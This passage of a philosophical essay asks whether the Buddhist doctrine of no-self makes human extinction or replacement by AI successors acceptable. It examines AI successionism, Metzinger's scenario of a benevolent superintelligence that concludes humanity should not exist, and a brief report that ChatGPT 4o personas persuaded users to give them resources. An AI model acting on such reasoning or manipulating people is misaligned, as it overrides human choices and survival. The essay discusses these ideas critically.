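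A determined defender of replacement could reply that the successors will live another 320 billion years between them in the same forty years, and more happily. Reductionism about persons gives replacement some support here. Parfit thinks it is plainly true that a benefit to a stranger cannot compensate me for a burden. He distinguishes this from the claim that the benefit cannot morally outweigh my burden, which utilitarians deny. He argues that their denial becomes more plausible if the boundaries between lives are less deep than we thought. But he does not think reductionism proves the utilitarians right, and he finds it implausible, even for a reductionist, to give no weight to how benefits and burdens are shared out.

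The reply would also justify much more than the end of a species. If happier successors made up for the plague, killing one healthy man in his sleep would be acceptable whenever somebody could replace him with a happier man. Most people will think this counts against the reply. Reductionism about humanity does not answer this objection, because the objection is about the man who was killed, whatever species his replacement belongs to.

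We can remove the killing from the example. Suppose everyone alive today freely decides to have no children and lives a full life, and engineers make one successor for each person who dies. Within about a century there are no humans left. Anyone who still objects must be objecting to something other than early death or coercion, such as the end of the human species or the break in the line of descent.

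Here the argument from no-self has more force, since it removes the idea that some further being called Humanity has died. It does not show that the objection is mistaken. A reductionist who wants a counterpart of Relation R for humanity could say that what matters is that each generation passes on its genes, skills and stories to the next. That would be a reason to prefer the gradual version, though little of what we now care about might be left after ten generations. Another reductionist could say that only the experiences matter, whoever has them. Neither view follows from the facts about what humanity consists in. A language is nothing over and above the habits of its speakers, yet many people are sorry when its last speaker dies, even if the speakers' grandchildren are happily speaking another one.

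## Have Buddhists been less attached to the survival of their community or of humanity?

A believer in no-self can consistently care whether humanity survives, or not care, so we have to look at what Buddhists have written and done. They have written very calmly about the end of the world, but they have often been far from calm when they thought their own community might disappear.

### The burning of the world

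In dhamma.gift's translation of the Pali discourse *Seven Suns*, the Buddha tells his monks how the world will end. First, no rain falls for hundreds of thousands of years, and the plants die. A second sun then dries up the streams, a third dries up the Ganges and the other great rivers, and a fourth dries up the lakes they flow from. The ocean shrinks to puddles under the fifth sun. The earth and Sineru, the king of mountains, smoke like a potter's kiln under the sixth sun and burn away under the seventh, leaving no ash.

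After each stage the Buddha draws the same lesson, that conditioned things are unreliable and that this is "enough to become dispassionate toward them". He wants each monk to stop relying on things that will not last, and the end of the world is his largest example. He doesn't suggest that anyone should try to prevent the fire or grieve over it, and he doesn't mention people, who would presumably starve long before the second sun rose.

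The Buddha then tells the monks about Sunetta, a teacher of the distant past who is presumably the Sunetra whom Vasubandhu discussed. Sunetta practised loving-kindness for seven years, and as a result stayed away from this world while it ended and formed again seven times. Each time it dissolved, he lived in a heaven called the realm of streaming radiance, and each time it formed again, he was reborn in an empty palace as the god Brahmā. Although the destruction of seven worlds had not harmed him, the Buddha says that he was not free from suffering, because he was still being born and dying.

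Most other beings escape the fire in the same way. In *What Came First*, a translation of the *Aggañña Sutta*, the Buddha says that when the cosmos contracts, most beings are reborn in the realm of streaming radiance. When it expands, they return here, at first as sexless creatures made of mind, who float in the air, feed on rapture and glow with their own light. A sweet skin forms on the dark water below them, as on cooling milk-rice. One of them tastes it with a finger, and craving begins. As they keep eating, their light goes out and their bodies become solid. The better-looking ones start to despise the others. Later they develop two sexes, hoard rice and steal it from each other, and finally choose a king to punish the thieves.

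The Buddha tells this story to two men from brahmin families whom other brahmins had insulted for joining him. Those brahmins claimed to be born from the mouth of God, and he answers that all classes of people descended from the same greedy beings. The scholar Richard Gombrich reads much of the story as satire, so the Buddha may not have meant it as natural history. But later Buddhists took it as an account of human origins, in which humanity is a condition that beings fell into through craving. On this account, the beings existed before they became human, and most of them will continue to exist after humanity ends.

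### Seven days of swords

Humanity comes closest to dying out in the *Cakkavatti-Sīhanāda Sutta* (dhamma.gift). In this story, people once lived for eighty thousand years. Then a king neglected to give property to the poor, and some of them began to steal. At first he gave the thieves enough to live on, but this encouraged others to steal, so he had the next thief beheaded. Robbers copied him and made swords of their own. Lying, adultery, hatred and other vices followed, and people's lives became shorter as each one spread.

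In one discourse, the Buddha says that people will one day live for only ten years. Girls will marry at five, there will be no butter or salt, and the language will have no word for "moral". For seven days people will mistake one another for wild animals and kill one another. A few will hide in forests and mountains and live on roots and fruit. When they come out, they will be overjoyed and say, "Good beings, I see that you are alive!" They will decide to give up killing, and their children will live to twenty. As people give up other vices, their lives will lengthen again to eighty thousand years, and a new Buddha, Metteyya (Maitreya in Sanskrit), will appear among them. Anālayo (2014) translates one of the Chinese versions of the discourse in *Maitreya and the Wheel-turning King*.

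The Buddha clearly regards the collapse as a disaster caused by bad government, and the recovery as good. Nobody in the story welcomes the massacre as a release from suffering. But humanity never quite dies out, so a reader who believes the prophecy has little reason to fear extinction. She might be calm about a nuclear war because she is confident that some people will survive it, not because she is detached from humanity.

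### The blind turtle

Buddhists also have a reason to value human life in particular. In a discourse translated at Access to Insight, the Buddha asks his monks to imagine the whole earth under water, with a yoke that has a single hole drifting on the surface. A blind turtle comes up once every hundred years, and being born human is as unlikely as the turtle putting its neck through the hole. It is equally rare for a Buddha to appear and for his teaching to be known. All three have now happened, so the monks have a duty to use the opportunity to contemplate suffering, its cause and the way to end it. A note in dhamma.gift's *Saṁyutta Nikāya* explains that the talk of chance is rhetorical, since Buddhists hold that a human birth has definite causes.

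If human life offers the best chance of awakening, human extinction would be a serious loss, because beings reborn as animals or gods would find it harder to escape suffering. But a traditional believer would not consider the loss final. According to Buddhist texts, thousands of other worlds have human beings in them, and this world will one day form again, so beings could still seek awakening as humans after humanity on Earth had ended.

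This comfort depends on belief in rebirth and in other inhabited worlds, so the scriptures' calm tone is poor evidence that the doctrine of no-self makes people care less about humanity.

### Wanting it all to end

Buddhists who take the scriptures seriously also have a reason not to welcome extinction. In *Itivuttaka 49* the Buddha describes two opposite mistakes. Some beings enjoy existence so much that they recoil from any teaching about ending it. Others are so disgusted with existence that they long for annihilation. They think that "this self" will be destroyed at death, and that this will be peaceful and exquisite. Buddhists call this longing *vibhava-taṇhā*, craving for non-existence, and count it as a form of attachment. People who feel it also misunderstand no-self, because they believe they have a self that death could destroy.

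In a Tricycle essay on the mass extinction of species, the author asks whether Buddhists should have any problem with extinction, since the word *nirvana* literally means something like it. The author answers that to desire non-existence, or knowingly acquiesce in extinction, would be craving for non-existence. The extinction Buddhists want is that of greed, hatred and delusion.

The discourse is only about a person's own annihilation. Extending it to human extinction seems fair for someone who would be relieved to see the last of humanity, since he feels the same disgust on a larger scale. It seems less fair for someone who isn't troubled by the prospect but would do nothing to bring it about. The monk who sees clearly in *Itivuttaka 49* craves neither existence nor non-existence, and Sāriputta took the same attitude to his own death. So the doctrine rules out longing for humanity's end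 but leaves room for equanimity about it. The essay also gives a separate reason, that enormous numbers of beings would suffer as they died out.

### Accepting the end in order to prevent it

The Vietnamese Zen monk Thich Nhat Hanh, who founded the Plum Village monastery in France, spoke about human extinction more directly than most Buddhist teachers. In a 2012 interview with The Ecologist, *In 100 years there may be no more humans on planet Earth*, he says that global warming might wipe out humanity within a century. He recalls that a warming 251 million years ago destroyed 95 per cent of species and that life eventually recovered. He says people have to accept "that hard fact" without despairing, because in Buddhism there is ultimately no birth and no death. "After extinction things will reappear in other forms," he says, adding that many species sometimes have to disappear before the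 Earth can regain its balance.

Although this sounds like detachment from the species, Nhat Hanh (2008) had already explained in *The World We Have* what he thought acceptance was for. Buddhists traditionally remind themselves that they will grow old, fall ill, die and lose everyone they love. He extends this practice to civilisation with a breathing exercise in which people remind themselves with each breath that their civilisation will die and that nothing can save it.

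He thinks people already have the technology to save the planet, such as wind and solar power, but are too angry, frightened and busy to cooperate in using it. Those who accept that civilisation must end some day will stop panicking and may then be able to postpone the end.

Nhat Hanh's main evidence is about illness. A nun from Hanoi, whose doctor had given her a few months to live, came to stay at Plum Village before going home to die. She accepted her death completely and refused to see another doctor until she was about to leave, when she learned that the cancer had almost disappeared. More than fourteen years later she was healthier than ever. One recovery is very weak evidence of what acceptance does for patients, and even weaker evidence of what it would do for a civilisation. Nhat Hanh's advice may still be good, but he doesn't show that it works, and acceptance might just as easily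 make people less willing to give up their cars.

The comfort he offers is also limited. He compares a person to a wave who is afraid of falling until she realises that she is water, and can then "collapse and tumble with joy". An extract from Plum Village's *Longer readings on Buddhism and the environment* similarly predicts that humans will disappear until the Earth can "bring us forth again in new forms". Calling these later creatures "us" stretches the word. If someone hopes that her grandchildren will have grandchildren, the evolution of different animals a hundred million years later does not fulfil that hope.

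Nhat Hanh still wanted humans to survive. In his introduction to the book, the journalist Alan Weisman describes visiting a Korean monastery whose monks were fighting a plan to tunnel a motorway beneath it. He asked the head monk whether this conflicted with non-attachment, and whether preserving anything was pointless if everything is impermanent. The monk agreed that the world is impermanent, but said that people have a duty to protect it while they live on it, just as they keep their bodies healthy while they seek enlightenment.

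Other Buddhists have organised to do this. An editorial from Buddhistdoor Global recommends One Earth Sangha, which brings Buddhist practice to the climate movement, and Extinction Rebellion Buddhists, who take part in protests. It then quotes Nhat Hanh's remarks about extinction to offer spiritual comfort. Buddhistdoor Global has also criticised longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, because some of them treat climate change as a minor threat to humanity. The introduction to a special section of Tricycle mentions the historian Johan Elverskog's work on how Buddhist cultures helped to degrade their environments, and his view that Buddhists have greatly changed their approach in the last two centuries. The same introduction expresses the hope that we might "preserve humanity's place in the cycle of samsara", which is striking because Buddhists traditionally hope to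 leave that cycle.

### Saving the teaching

Buddhists have worked longest and hardest to preserve the Buddha's teaching, though they expected from early on that it would disappear. In one discourse the Buddha predicts that it will last only five hundred years, instead of a thousand, because he has agreed to ordain women, though many scholars doubt that he said this. Later authors wrote whole prophecies about its decline. The project 84000, which translates the Tibetan Buddhist canon, counts *The Questions of Candragarbha* among them. As the predicted dates passed, Buddhists calculated new ones. In Sri Lanka and South-East Asia, many came to expect that the teaching would last five thousand years.

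They might have concluded that there was no point in resisting. Instead they went to great lengths to slow the decline or to prepare for it:

- According to later Sri Lankan commentaries, monks kept reciting the scriptures from memory during a terrible famine in the first century BCE. When they were too weak to sit up, they rested their heads on mounds of sand and went on reciting. Soon afterwards, monks wrote the scriptures down.
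- In the early seventh century, the Chinese monk Jingwan began carving scriptures on stone at Fangshan, near present-day Beijing, so that people could recover them after the teaching had vanished. Others continued the work, with interruptions, for about a thousand years, and carved more than fourteen thousand slabs.
- In 1007 the Japanese statesman Fujiwara no Michinaga buried scriptures on a mountain in a bronze container, to await the coming of Maitreya.
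- After the British conquered Upper Burma in 1885, the monk Ledi Sayadaw taught ordinary people doctrine and meditation so that the teaching would not die out. The historian Erik Braun traces the modern insight meditation movement largely to this effort.

Insight meditation, which people now practise to loosen their sense of self, became popular partly because Buddhists worried about the survival of their religion.

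The Buddha compared his teaching to a raft, which a traveller should leave on the bank after crossing the river. These Buddhists could reply that other people still had to cross. That is a good reason to preserve the teaching, and it does not require believing in a self or being attached to Buddhism for its own sake. It is hard to tell from outside whether a monk who recites scriptures while he starves is attached to his tradition or compassionate towards later generations. In either case, he believes that everything is impermanent and still cares very much whether the tradition survives.

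### Monks who fear that their people will disappear

Some Buddhist monks have extended this concern from the teaching to the nation and have helped to justify violence. In Myanmar, the monk Wirathu became known around 2013 for sermons that portrayed Muslims as a threat to Buddhism and to the Burmese. He and others warned that Buddhists had already lost Indonesia and other countries to Islam. About 88 per cent of Myanmar's people were Buddhist and about 4 per cent were Muslim, according to the 2014 census. Ma Ba Tha, a monk-led organisation whose name refers to protecting race and religion, campaigned for four laws that parliament passed in 2015. One regulated marriages between Buddhist women and men of other religions. In 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, most of them Muslims, into Bangladesh.

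Later that year Sitagu Sayadaw, one of the country's most respected monks, preached to army officers and retold a story from the *Mahāvaṃsa*, a Sri Lankan chronicle from about the fifth century CE. King Duṭṭhagāmaṇī has defeated a Tamil king but cannot enjoy his victory because so many people have died. Eight enlightened monks console him by saying that he has killed only one and a half human beings. The one had converted to Buddhism, and the half had only taken up its moral rules. The rest, they say, were unbelievers and counted for no more than animals. The monks don't appeal to no-self. If nobody is ultimately a person, that is as true of Buddhists as of unbelievers, and the excuse would not favour the king's side.

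Nationalist monks in Sri Lanka have relied on the same chronicle. Sinhalese Buddhists are a large majority on the island, but many see themselves as a small nation with nowhere else to go, next to tens of millions of Tamils in southern India. Monks opposed concessions to Tamil separatists during the civil war of 1983 to 2009. After the war, the organisation Bodu Bala Sena ("Buddhist Power Force") turned against Muslims, and deadly riots followed one of its rallies in 2014.

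Majorities in many countries, including some with hardly any Buddhists, fear that a minority will replace them, so the doctrine of no-self probably did not cause the fear. Colonial rule, civil war and competition for land and power explain much more of it. But Wirathu and Sitagu were trained in a tradition that has taught no-self for over two thousand years, and they were still intensely attached to the survival of their people. This is good evidence that learning the doctrine is not enough to detach someone from their group. The doctrine may still have had some effect, since these monks might have been even more nationalistic without it. Other monks with similar training behaved very differently. In 2013 an abbot in the Burmese town of Meiktila sheltered hundreds of people, many of them Muslims, in his monastery while a mob attacked their neighbourhood.

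Someone defending the supposed Buddhist precedent could say that the nationalists have not really understood no-self. That is surely true by Buddhist standards, but it would also be true of nearly everyone who might accept the doctrine after reading Parfit.

### No-self in wartime Japan

In Japan, Buddhists used no-self to make death and killing seem less important. Brian Victoria, a Zen priest and historian, collected many examples in *Zen at War* (1997). Sugimoto Gorō, an army officer who practised Zen and died fighting in China in 1937, wrote that Zen was valuable to soldiers because it helped them get rid of the self and become one with the emperor. In 1939 the Zen master Harada Daiun taught that a soldier who marched or shot when told to was expressing the highest wisdom. D. T. Suzuki, who popularised Zen in the West, wrote that when a true swordsman has to kill, the sword does the killing,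 not the man. He also quoted the seventeenth-century master Takuan, who described the swordsman, the sword and the victim as equally empty.

Takuan's reasoning is close to an argument that early Buddhists rejected, Pakudha's claim that a sword passes harmlessly between the elements of a man. Sugimoto's reasoning is more relevant to succession, because he wanted soldiers to care less about their own survival but not less about Japan's. He asked them to transfer their attachment from themselves to the emperor and the nation, as if these were real in a way that persons were not. A consistent believer in no-self would have said that a nation is only a name for people and their relations. On this evidence, people who stop valuing their own lives may become more useful to a group that will do anything to survive.

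In 2001, partly in response to Victoria's book, the largest branch of the Rinzai school apologised for its wartime conduct. The Sōtō Zen school had done so in 1992, before the book appeared. Some scholars think Victoria treated individuals unfairly. Kemmyō Taira Satō, a Buddhist priest who had studied with Suzuki, argued in *The Eastern Buddhist* in 2008 that Victoria had taken Suzuki's words out of context. According to Satō, Suzuki was writing about the self-mastery of swordsmen in earlier centuries, and in letters and elsewhere he criticised militarism and opposed war with the United States. Victoria replied that Suzuki had also written for an army officers' journal in 1941 about the Zen warrior's readiness to die. Suzuki may well have disliked the war while supplying ideas that helped others to fight it.

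Scholars also disagree about how much the ideas mattered. Christopher Ives, in *Imperial-Way Zen* (2009), puts less weight on Zen teachings about enlightenment and more on Buddhist institutions' long habit of serving the state. The government had attacked Buddhism as foreign in the nineteenth century, and Buddhist leaders were eager to prove their loyalty. Japanese Christians and followers of Shinto supported the war too, and soldiers in many other armies have died willingly without any theory of the self. Victoria's examples show that respected teachers put no-self to this use, but not whether Japanese soldiers who practised Zen were less afraid to die than those who did not.

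Aum Shinrikyo, a movement with partly Buddhist roots, did look forward to the death of most of humanity. Its leader, Asahara Shōkō, drew on Tibetan Buddhism, Hinduism and the Book of Revelation, and its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Asahara taught that killing people could save them from accumulating bad karma and send them to a better rebirth. That idea depends more on rebirth than on no-self. He also expected his followers to survive the coming catastrophe and build a new civilisation, so they too hoped their own group would survive.

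### What surveys have asked

Historical cases like these are bound to be selective. A good survey could compare how bad ordinary Buddhists and similar people of other religions think it would be if humanity died out. None of the following surveys does this.

*Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports the five studies that come closest to measuring attachment to humanity's survival, with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. Participants thought that preventing human extinction should be a priority for society and deserved far more resources, and the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent. But the studies did not compare the effects of religious doctrines. An older survey, *Beliefs about Human Extinction*, found that 45 per cent of almost 600 respondents believed humans would become extinct, and that secular people were more likely than Protestants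 to believe it. That comparison did not include Buddhists, and it would tell us little about detachment even if it had, because people can expect extinction without minding it less.

Surveys about religion and the end of the world have a similar problem. When Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they were living in the end times, 47 per cent of Christians and 29 per cent of people from other religions said yes, but there were too few Buddhists to report separately. IFLScience's *Nearly a third of Americans believe that the world will end* describes a study by University of British Columbia researchers, who asked 3,400 people about such beliefs and their attitudes to risk. Longform.social lists the religious groups in a 2025 survey on the same subject: Catholics, two kinds of Protestant, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

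Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* found only modest differences in views on life extension among the large religious groups in the United States, which do not include Buddhists. There seems to be no survey comparing Buddhists' views with others' on whether AI should succeed humanity.

*Different religions associated with different climate change beliefs, study finds* (Dolan, 2015) reports a survey of 1,927 Australians that compared Buddhists with secular people and with Christians who did or did not read the Bible literally. Buddhists and literalist Christians were at opposite ends of the range on climate change, and both groups of Christians were the least engaged with it. This is slight evidence against the idea that Buddhists are indifferent to the world's future. But people can worry about climate change for the sake of animals, or of people alive today, without thinking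 about human extinction, and Australian Buddhists may differ from their neighbours in politics and education as well as belief. A survey that asked about extinction would still have to separate the effect of belief in no-self from that of belief in rebirth, which it could do by asking each person about both.

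## What does no-self suggest about being succeeded by AI?

There is no survey evidence on what believers in no-self think of AI successors. But most of the reasons given by people who publicly favour such successors have nothing to do with the self.

### What AI successionists argue

In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel calls for a new humanism to oppose AI successionists. She defines them as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and "the next step in cosmic evolution" (quoted in Torres, *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, 2026). Because they believe AI systems could become our moral superiors, they think it would be wrong to hold these systems back, or even to align them with human values. They would hand over the world even if humanity then died out.

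The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella calls such an heir a "worthy successor". A *Wired* report from June 2025, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints in part, describes a symposium of that name. Faggella thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine "the future path of life itself".

In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. According to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace our species, although he did not say in the post what should happen to humans after the handover.

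The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, sorts the ideas that successionists draw on into four groups:

- Humanity is not worth much. People are cruel and irrational, or they have treated animals and the environment so badly that it would be fair for something better to replace them.
- AI deserves to inherit. Moral progress has meant caring about more and more kinds of beings, so favouring humans over digital minds is a prejudice like racism. AI systems are also our children, or "mind children", as the roboticist Hans Moravec called them.
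- Succession is inevitable, so the only choice is whether to hasten it or wait for someone else to do it.
- The strong should replace the weak, an idea that Kulveit traces to Nietzsche and the Italian Futurists.

No-self is not among the ideas Kulveit describes. He took his examples from posts and manifestos and did not survey anyone, so some successionists may hold the doctrine without mentioning it. At least one of the ideas is hard to reconcile with no-self. Moravec described future machines as "ourselves in more potent form", which is most comforting to someone who believes they will somehow live on in those machines.

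### Buddhist writers on AI

Krašovec thinks that machines may be better suited to awakening than humans, and that Buddhism might reach its full development only in machines, as "xenobuddhism". If he were right, Buddhists would have a religious reason to welcome such machines, but not to want humans gone.

The newsletter essay *Robo-Monks* says Buddhists were early adopters of AI because of their teachings on impermanence, non-self, and causes and conditions. Its examples include Buddharoid, a robot monk from Kyoto University, and a memorial service that the New York Zen Center held for an AI companion named Data. But people can welcome a robot into a temple without wanting AI to succeed humanity.

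The forum post *Why does the road to AGI lead to a temple* applies non-attachment to AI instead of to humans. It predicts that a fully awakened AI would see that everything is empty, lose interest in computing power and in copying itself, and cut off its own electricity. Such an AI would not succeed us. The prediction is doubtful even in Buddhist terms, because the Buddha is said to have taught for about forty-five years after his awakening.

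Other Buddhists are alarmed by AI. *Μια σέχτα στην Αμερική θέλει να σώσει την ανθρωπότητα από το AI* ("A sect in America wants to save humanity from AI"), a 2026 article in the Greek magazine LiFO, is about a Buddhist group in Vermont that attracted wide attention when its leader, Soryu Forall, warned that AI threatens human consciousness. In *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, Hershock (2025) warns readers against promised utopias of nearly effortless satisfaction. Although these writers share a tradition that teaches no-self, it has not led them to a single view of AI.

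### The case for accepting AI successors

The best argument from no-self to accepting AI successors probably goes like this:

1. Neither a person nor a species has a lasting core, so no deep fact makes our altered descendants "us" and AI systems "them".
2. What matters is either that certain relations continue, such as memory, teaching and shared projects, or that whoever exists has a good life.
3. AI systems formed from human culture would stand in some of those relations to us, and they might have good lives.
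4. Being succeeded by the right AI systems could therefore preserve much of what matters, and people have less reason to dread it than they think.

Buddhist philosophy supports step 1 well. Tormen (2023) finds in *Buddhism Has Always Been Posthuman* that Buddhists, especially those of the Mahāyāna, agree with posthumanist philosophers in rejecting essences and in not placing humans at the centre of things.

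This step is also a problem for some opponents of AI successionism. According to Torres, many people in Silicon Valley who reject it still want posthumans to take over from our species, as long as the posthumans are "extensions of us", such as people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds. Suppose a man uploads his mind and keeps upgrading it for ten thousand years, until none of his memories, tastes or aims are left. He may prefer this to a future run by an AI that was never human, because he feels he will still be there in the first future. He would have psychological continuity with the final result but no direct connections to it, so on Parfit's view he may have little more reason to care about it than about the AI.

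But the lack of a deep fact does not make sudden replacement after a plague as good as a gradual change.

Step 2 combines two arguments that support different kinds of successor. If relations matter, our successors should remember us and continue some of our projects, and a blissful being that engineers made from scratch would be a poor substitute. If only welfare matters, it doesn't matter whether our successors learned anything from humans, and the best ones might be nothing like us.

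In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns about the welfare version: utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AI systems and might risk human extinction to create it. Tormen identifies utilitarianism as the ethical common ground between Buddhism and transhumanism, so a Buddhist who agrees with him would need an answer to Hendrycks's warning. No-self might make the utilitarian argument harder for her to resist, since she could not object that the bliss would belong to the wrong beings. She could still object that risking eight billion lives is a bad way to reduce suffering.

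An essay on the website of Ljudmila, a Slovenian arts association, asks whether anyone could object to a world of AI systems without people for reasons other than our species' self-interest. It considers whether such a world would lack art, or whether superintelligent systems would themselves find art worth making. If they would, an art lover would have one fewer impersonal objection, but a person can also value human art because humans made it, much as a mother values her daughter's drawings.

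Step 3 is stronger than it may look. Parfit took some comfort in his links to later people who would remember him or act on his advice. An AI that had read his books could do both. An AI might also know more about how an ordinary twentieth-century diarist thought than her great-grandchildren do, even though only they inherited any of her genes.

Still, these links are much weaker than Relation R, because a system that learned from billions of people's writing does not have any one person's memories or intentions. How much it inherits from us depends on its designers. Krašovec recommends letting machines develop their own forms of intelligent behaviour instead of building in a theory of intelligence based on ours. A designer who followed his advice might produce a system that inherits less from us, which would weaken the relational case for accepting it as a successor.

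Even if every step of the argument from no-self holds, it gives someone a reason to be less distressed by certain kinds of succession, but no reason to bring them about. Kulveit complains that successionists often defend the claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the forms we are likely to get would be good. The argument from no-self supports at most the first claim.

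### The case for caution

A believer in no-self can use the same premises to argue against succession. If suffering matters equally whoever has it, the suffering of people who die or lose their livelihoods during a succession counts in full. It is also much more certain than the happiness of the successors. A gentle succession would avoid much of this suffering, but Kulveit thinks succession would come about mainly through force or trickery, because most people want their children to inherit the future.

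It is also uncertain whether AI successors would feel anything. If they did not, their world would contain no good lives. This is a decisive objection to succession for anyone who values happiness, but hardly one for someone who cares only about suffering, because a world without feeling is also a world without pain. A Buddhist who wants to raise this objection has to hold that something besides the absence of suffering is good, such as compassion or awakening. Crockett argues in *What AI Can't Know* that compassion cannot be programmed, since people develop ethical wisdom through their bodies and relationships. If that is right, AI successors would lack one of the things Buddhists most want to pass on.

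The opposite possibility, that the successors feel a great deal, may be worse. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger has argued for many years that researchers should not even risk creating artificial consciousness, because engineers could then copy suffering on a huge scale. Metzinger (2017), in *Die mitfühlende Superintelligenz, die Böses schafft*, gives four necessary conditions for suffering:

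- The system is conscious.
- It has a model of itself.
- It is in a negative state.
- It cannot recognise the self-model as a model, so it "sticks" to it and identifies with the state.

The fourth condition is close to what Buddhists call self-grasping. This suggests that a conscious AI might avoid suffering if it could recognize its self-model as a model. Metzinger thinks governments should fund research into whether anyone could reliably build an AI that does not suffer. Until somebody knows how to do this, the possibility that successors would be conscious is as much a reason for caution as the possibility that they would not be.

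Buddhists can also question the motives of people who are eager for succession. This eagerness may be a craving for non-existence. Musk's hope of sending superintelligence to the stars looks more like the opposite craving, for endless existence, with a machine in place of the self. Buddhists can criticise the claim that a worthy successor would be, in Faggella's words, "above man as man is above rodents". They traditionally count "I am worse than others" as a form of conceit, along with "I am better", because both put the self at the centre of the comparison.

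These diagnoses can help a person examine her own motives, but they are much less useful for deciding whether succession would be bad, because craving can lead someone to want a good thing. For example, a doctor who longs for fame may still cure her patients.

### A superintelligence that does not mind ending

Metzinger's moratorium is about what people might do to machines. He has also imagined what a machine might conclude about people. Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, describes the following scenario:

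1. A superintelligence far surpasses humans in both science and moral reasoning. It is benevolent and respects our interests and values.
2. It discovers that conscious creatures suffer much more than they notice, and that hardly any of them achieve even a neutral balance of good and bad experience.
3. It finds that suffering is more than the reverse of happiness, because it brings an urgent need for change and a sense of losing control. It decides that reducing suffering matters more than increasing joy.
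4. It knows that nobody can suffer from not existing.
5. It concludes that it would be best for future self-conscious beings on Earth never to exist. Humans cannot see this because evolution has given them an "existence bias", which makes them do almost anything to prolong their lives.

The superintelligence then "decides to act benevolently", but Metzinger does not say how. Anti-natalists, who think it is bad to be born, usually want people to stop having children and do not want to kill anyone. Metzinger stresses that the scenario is not a prediction and does not assign it a probability.

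Metzinger links existence bias to *bhava-taṇhā*, the Buddha's term for craving for existence. He also discusses a proposal by the neuroscientist Karl Friston that a brain predicts its own future existence and then acts to make the prediction come true. Metzinger wonders whether the sense of self is part of this self-fulfilling prediction. A superintelligence without existence bias would have no difficulty ending its own existence if it saw good reason to, or if it saw no good reason to go on.

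Metzinger is right that creatures who will do almost anything to stay alive may be poor judges of whether their lives are worth living, but their judgment could still be correct. The argument therefore depends on step 2, and he admits that this step may be false, or that people could make it false with meditation, drugs or changes to their brains.

Another problem is that evolution made people both want to live and hate pain, but the superintelligence dismisses the first attitude as a bias and builds its ethics on the second. It cannot justify this by saying that the badness of pain is a moral fact, because Metzinger thinks there are no moral facts and that the superintelligence is only trying to make our own values consistent. Someone who still values being alive after long reflection could reasonably say that it had left out one of her values.

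Buddhists would accept part of the scenario, that people crave existence and that ordinary life is less satisfying than it seems. But a being free of craving would not be inclined to end the world either. Traditional Buddhists would also deny that ending human births would end suffering, since beings would be reborn elsewhere. They might prefer Metzinger's alternative, Scenario 2, in which the AI guides people to a selfless form of awareness. He objects that even if everyone became a "vegan Buddha", wild animals would go on suffering.

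Successionists can't easily use the scenario, because it leads to a world without successors. If conscious life on Earth has mostly been bad for those who live it, that is a reason to be very careful about making more conscious beings, including artificial ones.

Gloor's *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* describes the superintelligence as one that people build to help them think about ethics. Such a helper could present its findings and let people decide. Metzinger ends by imagining that it gently tries to convince us. We would find it hard to know whether to trust an argument from a system so much cleverer than us. Kulveit warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. He notes that some personas of ChatGPT 4o, an older OpenAI model, got people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, probably without making any progress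 in ethics.

### Could no-self become a consolation?

Kulveit also suggests why people might come to believe in succession whether or not the arguments for it are good. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they keep building it and want to think of themselves as good. Others grieve at the thought that human achievements will stop mattering, dread extinction, or fear ending up on the wrong side of history. Kulveit expects people under this strain to adopt and spread ideas that relieve it, such as that their work is heroic, that they are on the right side of history, and that the future will be good.

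No-self could relieve some of this strain. *AI Is Forcing Humanity to Face a Question the Buddha Asked*, a newsletter essay by Buddhist Psychology (2026), says that most fears about AI are fears about identity, such as "Maybe I'm replaceable." The essay is about work and self-worth, and it may well help a translator whose clients now use a machine. But it would misuse the doctrine to extend this comfort to extinction by saying that there was never a humanity to lose. People who fear extinction are often afraid for their children, who can die whether or not they have selves.

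No-self is less suited to making builders feel heroic. For that, somebody would have to combine it with another idea, perhaps that building a compassionate AI is a way of keeping the bodhisattva vow. The belief that succession is inevitable is a simpler comfort and seems to be more common. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, recalls a man at a large AI company who told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his "preferred outcome", but that he could see no other once people had built superintelligence. He said this casually, and he did not need a theory of persons to feel resigned.

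In a comment on Kulveit's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that it is bad form to psychologise political opponents before answering their arguments. He thought someone could write a very similar essay about the spread of concern for AI safety. He would have preferred three separate posts: a neutral one about how systems of ideas spread, one arguing that successionism is false, and one about why it spreads.

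Kulveit did include some direct arguments in an appendix, such as that humans are still far from the limits of their own wisdom and should improve it before considering any handover. In reply to Ngo, he said he had somewhat similar concerns about the ideas of people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. He also said that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it, almost regardless of what the ideology is. That remark supports Ngo's objection more than it answers it, because if such explanations weaken true and false beliefs alike, they don't help anyone tell which are true.

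Likewise, the fact that no-self would console a worried engineer is no evidence that it is false, and Buddhists have always recommended it partly because they think it relieves suffering. Kulveit's account is more useful as a warning to the engineer, who could ask whether she applies the doctrine evenly. If she says that humanity is only a convenient label but still cares a lot about who gets the credit for her discoveries, she is probably using no-self as an excuse. The Tibetan monastics' answers about death also suggest that the doctrine may console people less than they expect. Nobody has tested whether people who work on AI find comfort in it, or whether those who do become more willing to risk other people's lives.

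### Who may decide

Two people could agree completely about no-self and still disagree about whether an AI system can feel, how likely a good succession is, and whether future happiness can make up for deaths today. They could also disagree about who has the right to decide, a question Kulveit says successionists often avoid.

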